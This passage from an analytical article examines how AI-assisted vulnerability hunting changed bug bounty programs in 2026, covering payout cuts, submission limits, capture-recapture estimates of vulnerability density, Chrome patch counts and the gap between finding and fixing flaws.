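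GitHub, which runs its program on HackerOne, still pays bounties but has changed who gets them. It welcomes AI tools and requires a working demonstration of the flaw. Minor findings that lead to a fix but pose no significant risk now earn branded merchandise instead of money. Then, in July, GitHub (2026) announced an invite-only tier that pays $30,000 or more for a critical flaw, while the public program pays $10,000. The public rate had been $20,000 to $30,000 or more, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026). A hunter can qualify for the invite-only tier with one critical finding or seven low-severity ones, which pay $250 each, so someone with a good system for finding small bugs can still get in.

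This is close to what Prins recommended in 2025, except that GitHub also limits who may submit. Hunters get up to four initial reports if their Signal, HackerOne's average of reputation per report, is below a threshold. The team behind Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers, went further after receiving more than 30 reports between mid-December and mid-January. Node.js' *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* explains that hunters need a Signal of at least 1.0 and that, since February 2026, newcomers without one have to contact the team over Slack. Apple, which does not need a platform to attract hunters, capped open reports in August, according to Ticong (2026) in *Apple Caps Bug-Bounty Reports After AI Slop Flood*.

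These measures screen senders because reviewing each report takes too long. They would stop a careless novice but perhaps not an experienced researcher, who has the track record needed to meet a Signal threshold. Ross McKerchar, the security chief at Sophos, said that AI agents were also leading experienced researchers astray.

### The Internet Bug Bounty

HackerOne also cut back in spring 2026, when it stopped taking new submissions to the Internet Bug Bounty, a program for open-source software. Software companies had funded the program since 2012, and it had awarded more than $1.5 million. In a statement quoted in Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*, HackerOne said AI was helping people find flaws faster than open-source projects could fix them, and didn't blame slop. The program had spent 80% of its payouts on discoveries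 and 20% on repairs, and HackerOne wanted to reconsider those incentives.

Node.js paused its bounty program as a result, citing the loss of funding in *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding*. A month earlier, Google had stopped accepting AI-generated reports in its own open-source program. Brumley calls this kind of ban a mistake.

In May, hunters who were still waiting for payment learned that the rates had changed.

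| Severity | Earlier payout | Payout from May 2026 | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | $9,250 | $2,257 | 76% |
| High | $4,429 | $1,009 | 77% |
| Medium | $1,843 | $297 | 84% |
| Low | $597 | $68 | 89% |

Lyons asked HackerOne whether AI-generated reports had played a part in the pause and the cuts. A spokesperson didn't answer directly but said that payouts adjust automatically to what sponsors contribute, as described on the program's page. That may well explain the new rates, but HackerOne had earlier cited AI-assisted research as a reason for the pause.

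Jakub Ciolek had reported two flaws in Argo CD, a software deployment tool, the previous autumn and was still waiting in May for the roughly $8,500 he expected. He accepted that the economics had changed, and even thought that programs should pay less for discovery and more for checking and repair, but he objected that HackerOne had applied the lower rates to finished work. Another hunter received $297 for a medium-severity flaw reported under the old rates. Ciolek argued that if rewards can fall after the work is done, serious researchers will treat that as a risk or stop taking part. GitHub avoided this problem by honoring its old rates for every report sent before the change.

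### Does AI strengthen the crowd?

In November 2026, Sprague told Zorz that AI makes the crowd of independent hunters stronger but lowers the value of routine findings (*What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO*, 2026). She argues that models trained on similar data share the same blind spots, so running more of them adds less variety than asking more people. She would not predict how long people will remain better than AI at judging what a flaw means for a business.

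As evidence, Sprague cites a 26% year-over-year rise in payouts in the first half of 2026, to more than $47 million. Annual payouts grew more slowly, rising 10% from $81 million in the year to June 2025 to $89.1 million in the next. If all these figures count the same payments, hunters earned about $42 million in the second half of 2025, slightly less than a year earlier, and all the growth came in the first half of 2026. Payouts per valid report barely moved over the two years, from about $954 to $966. That contradicts the prediction that AI would make bounties collapse. But HackerOne's totals don't show whether skilled hunters gained at the expense of those who find routine bugs, as Sprague says, because they don't separate the two groups.

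She also cites a HackerOne survey of 408 active researchers, in which 68% said AI had pushed them toward more complex, better-paid bugs and 72% named business logic as their fastest-growing category. Because the survey covered only active researchers, it missed anyone who had quit because of AI.

The same survey complicates her argument about variety, because people add variety to the extent that they look where the models don't. If 85% of researchers are building their AI skills, as they reported, many will be using the same few models, and the crowd will share more of those models' blind spots. Lee's account of duplicate reports in open-source programs suggests that this is already happening.

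Both platforms also have a commercial reason to describe the flood of reports as serious but manageable, since they sell bounty programs and help with triage. HackerOne's 2026 report follows its main findings with links to matching products. The company has also previewed an automated testing service, although Prins had said that betting on one hackbot was like hiring a single tester. SecurityInformed's *HackerOne* describes the service as continuously proving that flaws are exploitable. Bugcrowd uses AI to sort its queue. Elastic uses HackerOne's AI as a first filter but built a second system behind it, because generic analysis kept mistaking features of Elastic's products for flaws.

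## What do bounty data suggest about how dense vulnerabilities are?

Many of the reports that swamped programs in 2026 described real flaws. How much fixing them improves security depends on vulnerability density, the number of findable flaws in software relative to the number people find and fix. Schneier (2014) raised the question in *Should U.S. Hackers Fix Cybersecurity Holes or Exploit Them?* while discussing whether US intelligence agencies should disclose the flaws they find or keep them for attacks. If flaws are sparse, each fix removes a noticeable share of the flaws an attacker could use. If they are dense, the US and China will mostly find different ones, and fixing one makes almost no difference.

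Schneier, a security technologist, thought that flaws were plentiful but some were much easier to find than others, so different people often found the same one. Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software, went unnoticed for two years before two researchers found it independently within two days of each other. Twelve years later, *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* (Schneier, 2026) still listed the number of vulnerabilities among the unknowns that will determine whether AI helps attackers or defenders more.

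### HackerOne's frog pond

HackerOne took up the question in April 2026. Aggarwal and Singh, in *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery*, used a method that the security researcher Dan Geer had borrowed from wildlife biology a decade earlier. To estimate how many frogs live in a pond, a biologist catches 41, marks them and lets them go. A week later the biologist catches 62, and 6 of them have marks. About a tenth of the second catch had marks, so the first catch was probably about a tenth of the pond:

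N = (n1 × n2) / m = (41 × 62) / 6 ≈ 424

Here n1 and n2 are the sizes of the two catches, m is the number of frogs in both, and N is the estimated total. To apply this to software, two teams search the same program independently and compare their lists. A large overlap suggests they have found most of the vulnerabilities.

Aggarwal and Singh also give a formula for cases where someone fixes the flaws from the first search before the second begins. It assumes that both searches catch the same share of the flaws present at the time. If they find n1 and n2 flaws, the original total is n1² / (n1 − n2). Two teams that find 80 flaws and then 60 are catching 25% each time, which implies 320 flaws at the start. An AI system that finds 800 and then 720 is catching 10% each time, which implies 8,000.

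They conclude that vulnerabilities are probably dense and always were. But the 800 and 720 are hypothetical, so the 8,000 only illustrates the formula. The estimate is also very sensitive to the second number. If the second search had found 760 flaws instead of 720, the estimate would double to 16,000.

Aggarwal and Singh's real evidence includes a two-week scan of Firefox in early 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 searched about 6,000 files, and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, confirmed 22 vulnerabilities. Fourteen were high severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity vulnerabilities Mozilla fixed in all of 2025. Decades of auditing had left serious flaws behind, though a single scan can't show how many. They also cite a test in which Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, wrote 181 working exploits, compared with two by Opus. Both models started from the same flaws, so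 the result is evidence of better exploitation and doesn't measure how dense vulnerabilities are.

### The calculation with XBOW's numbers

XBOW's record on HackerOne provides real data for a rough version of the frog calculation. The flaws that programs already knew about are the first catch, and XBOW's findings are the second. XBOW's 433 accepted reports and 208 duplicates add up to 641 flaws, of which 32% were already known. If XBOW was as likely to find a known flaw as an unknown one, the total number of findable flaws was about three times the number already known.

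Counting the 158 undecided reports as valid and new lowers the known share to 26% and raises the estimate to nearly four to one.

"Known" flaws here are mostly those that programs had heard about but not yet fixed, because nobody can find a fixed flaw again and report it as a duplicate. The ratio therefore compares all the findable flaws with the programs' backlog. It would be the same for 30 flaws with 10 known as for 3,000 with 1,000 known, so it can't give a density without the size of the backlog.

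The method assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find, which is false. Suppose a site has 100 easy flaws and 900 hard ones, and two searchers each find 80% of the easy ones and 5% of the hard ones. Each finds 125 flaws, about 66 of which are the same, so the formula gives a total of about 236 instead of 1,000. This probably makes XBOW's estimate too low, since XBOW concentrated on kinds of flaw that other people's tools also look for. Some of the 208 duplicates may also have matched earlier reports that the program had not accepted as valid. If a quarter of them did, the ratio would rise from 3.1 to 3.8.

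Other problems make the ratio look higher. Fewer people may have searched the VDPs behind many of XBOW's accepted reports, so a low overlap could mean only that few people had looked. Owners also keep adding code, and nobody has had time to report the flaws in the newest parts. Pooling all the programs hides the differences between them. If half of XBOW's flaws came from programs where 60% were already known and half from programs where 5% were, the combined ratio would be about 3, but the separate ratios would be 1.7 and 20.

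The three-to-one ratio is an illustration rather than a measurement, because many errors bias it in different directions. It fits poorly with the idea that owners already knew about nearly everything an automated tester could find, but so do the 433 accepted reports on their own.

### Older measurements

*Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) studied the bounties that 35 public HackerOne programs had paid up to February 2016. Most programs had a burst of discoveries in their first weeks. After that, the number of valid reports per week fell roughly in proportion to 1/t^0.4, where t is the time since launch, so a program ten times as old received about 40% as many.

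On this curve, total finds keep growing without limit, even though the falling rate might suggest that bugs are running out. If the rate falls as 1/t^0.4, the running total grows as t^0.6, so it rises by about half each time a program's age doubles. Maillart and colleagues also found reasons for the decline that have more to do with the hunters than the software. A hunter's chance of making many finds in one program fell faster than the total reward for them grew, so it paid to move on. For each new program that opened in a given month, every existing program received roughly one fewer report that month.

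Twice as many hunters was associated with about 2.1 times as many finds. This suggests that vulnerabilities are dense, because additional hunters in a nearly exhausted program would mostly have repeated what others had reported. However, programs with more software to attack probably also attracted more hunters.

A 2017 study by the think tank RAND measured overlap more directly. It found that outsiders discovered only 5.7% of a set of zero-day (unreported) vulnerabilities within a year, according to The Cipher Brief's *The Zero Day Dilemma*. At that rate, outsiders would need about 12 years to find half of the set. XBOW's 32% is much higher partly because XBOW could match any unfixed report, however old. The targets also differ, since a flaw worth keeping secret is presumably harder to find than most of what XBOW reported.

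### Signs of exhaustion in 2026

A duplicate rate from 2026 would be the most useful update. Sophos' *Bug bounties in the Mythos era* gives 7,091 submissions and 1,343 paid vulnerabilities since December 2017 for the security company's Bugcrowd program, but it doesn't separate duplicates from other unpaid reports. Duplicates seem to have increased in open-source software, where Lee and Torvalds both described many people reporting the same bugs. This needn't mean that fewer vulnerabilities are left to find, because the frog method requires independent searches, and people who run the same model over the same code will find the same flaws even if thousands of others remain.

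The number of valid reports on HackerOne was still rising, though probably by less than the 76% implied by its claim that the share of valid reports held steady. Hunters therefore had not run out of vulnerabilities to find, but the increase could have come from more searching, new code or programs that opened more of their software to hunters.

Sophos' own numbers suggest the opposite. The company paid for just over 50 reports in 2025, compared with an average of about 160 a year since launch. Flaws in its firewall have become harder to exploit, which Sophos takes as a sign that the product is better protected. The lower count could also mean that hunters moved to newer programs, as they did in Maillart's data.

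By March 2026, the Chrome browser had received more bug reports than in all of 2025, according to Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026). Google's AI agents were also searching the code and found a flaw that had been there for more than 13 years. In June, two releases together fixed 1,072 security flaws, more than the previous 23 releases combined.

Doug Turner, Chrome's director of engineering, told WIRED that summer that new finds seem to drop off in mature products once most of the flaws AI can find are gone. Chrome's next releases fit that description, with fixes falling from an average of 536 per release in June to 370 in a late-July release (SecurityWeek, *Google AI Uncovers 13-Year-Old Chrome Flaw Amid Record Patching Pace*) and 327 in Chrome 152 in August (Google, 2026).

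The October figure fits less well. *Memory Bugs Account for Most of Chrome's 353 New Security Fixes* (Arghire, 2026) reports 353 fixes in Chrome 156. Those fixes probably accumulated over a shorter period than August's 327, because Google had moved to a release every two weeks in September (Hale, 2026, *Google Chrome will now ship security updates every two weeks*). Fix counts also depend on how hard Google searches and how many known flaws are waiting to be fixed.

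The number of flaws a search finds also depends heavily on the searcher. ESET's security site WeLiveSecurity describes work by Yan Shoshitaishvili and his students at Arizona State University, who used as a benchmark the 479 flaws that Mythos had reportedly found in the Linux kernel. With older GPT models, they found about 300. Better workflows raised the count to about 600, and training the models on the properties of past flaws raised it to about 1,000.

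The frog formula could estimate the total number of flaws from how many appear on both lists. If 240 did, the estimate would be about 2,000, and if only 48 did, about 10,000. WeLiveSecurity doesn't report how many did.

### Reward prices

Buyers normally pay more for scarce things, so bounty prices might show which flaws have become plentiful. Google cut Chrome rewards in spring 2026. *Chrome Security 2026 Q2 Update* (Chromium, 2026) explains that the new amounts reflected how many flaws Google was finding and fixing with its own AI tools. In October, Google raised the base reward for memory corruption, in which a program can be made to read or write the wrong memory, from $500 to $2,000 (Gangwar, *Google will pay you up to $20,000 for Chrome security bugs*, 2026).

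| Finding in Chrome | Reward from October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Memory corruption, base rate | $2,000 |
| Medium-severity flaw unrelated to memory safety | $2,000 |
| Controlled read or crash in the browser, GPU or network process | $4,000 |
| Flaw in V8's sandbox | $5,000 |
| Write or use-after-free in the process that displays pages | Up to $8,000 |
| Controlled write | Up to $20,000 |

The spring cut shows that common flaws had become easy for Google to find. It doesn't show how many were left, because a report that duplicates the work of Google's own tools is worth little to Google however many similar flaws remain. Google says it wants reports that are "additive" to its internal finds.

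The October increase, which Kovacs calls a partial reversal, could mean that easy flaws were running out. Google may also have found that $500 was too little to keep good researchers interested.

Rewards for the hardest work are still high. Google now offers $250,000 for architectural flaws that give an attacker full administrative control in its cloud (Arghire, 2026, *Google Introduces $250,000 Root-in-Cloud Bug Bounty Reward*). It paid XBOW the same amount for the Chrome chain. Such cloud flaws may well be scarce, but the reward also reflects the damage they could do.

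### Will the supply run out?

Timothée Chauvin argues in *Vulnerabilities and exploits* that the amount of searching will eventually matter more than the number of flaws. When people did most of the searching, attackers and defenders each covered a small part of the code and rarely found the same flaws. Attackers can use only the flaws they find that defenders haven't also found, so a low overlap favors attackers. AI can search far more of the code. As defenders approach full coverage, the number of flaws attackers can use shrinks toward zero, even if the code originally held a huge number. On this view, Schneier's discouraging case, in which flaws are plentiful, depended on a shortage of people to look for them.

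Chauvin's best guess is that Mythos, together with earlier models and tools, has found 70–80% of the severe flaws in the code it reviewed, and that no later model will find as many old flaws as Mythos did. He reasons that severe flaws are usually easy to recognize when someone reads the right lines, and that nobody had examined most of this code for vulnerabilities.

He allows for exceptions, including use-after-free errors, in which a program keeps using memory it has released. Those exceptions matter in a browser, since they made up 125 of the 353 flaws fixed in Chrome 156. The Arizona team's jump from 300 to 1,000 is another reason to doubt that current methods are close to the limit.

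Software also keeps gaining new flaws, as Casey Ellis of Bugcrowd pointed out in 2025. Google says that bulk scanning can't keep up with the changes to Chrome, and that a small change in one place can make safe code elsewhere vulnerable. It therefore uses AI to check changes before they enter the codebase. Suppose developers add 10 flaws a week and searchers remove 5% of those present. The number of flaws settles at 200, where the 10 removed each week match the 10 added. If searchers remove 10% a week instead, it settles at 100. Parisa Tabriz, who runs Chrome, similarly told WIRED that the current spike would give way to "a new equilibrium".

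Any such level will vary by type of flaw. Michael Skelton of Bugcrowd told Sophos that authorization flaws, which let users reach data or functions they shouldn't have access to, once took years to surface in a program and can now surface within hours or days. A hunter finds one way around the access checks, then uses AI to try it throughout the customer's systems. Many of these flaws are probably copies of one mistake, so fixing the shared cause could remove them all, while fixing a single copy achieves little.

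Schneier wrote in 2014 that tools and coding practices that eliminate whole classes of flaw greatly improve security even if flaws are plentiful. Google is attempting this in Chrome by moving code to Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. It also hopes another technique will neutralize up to 90% of use-after-free flaws in one part of the graphics system.

### From finding to fixing

Attackers can still exploit a flaw that has been found but not fixed. About 45% of XBOW's findings were awaiting resolution in June 2025, and better AI has not closed the gap between finding and fixing flaws. In the 2025 final of a US government contest described by Aggarwal and Singh, AI systems found 86% of the flaws the organizers had planted but patched only 68%. The Arizona students found flaws faster than they could write reports with proposed fixes. Schneier is less confident that AI can patch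 flaws than that it can find them, because a patch often requires a broader understanding of the software and more testing.

Users then have to install the fix. Google needs one or two days to check and repair a Chrome bug and to test and release the fix, but the fix takes effect only when the user restarts the browser. Google is working on ways to replace parts of Chrome while it runs.

Many other products update slowly or never. Attackers can study a published patch to find the flaw it fixes, then attack anyone who hasn't installed it. Chauvin therefore expects 2026 and 2027 to be difficult, even if defenders win in the end. In 2025, about 4,000 newly published vulnerabilities were rated critical, while the US cybersecurity agency CISA added about 240 to its list of flaws that attackers were using. Chauvin thinks the difference is mostly because attackers lack time, and AI-written exploits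 would save them some.
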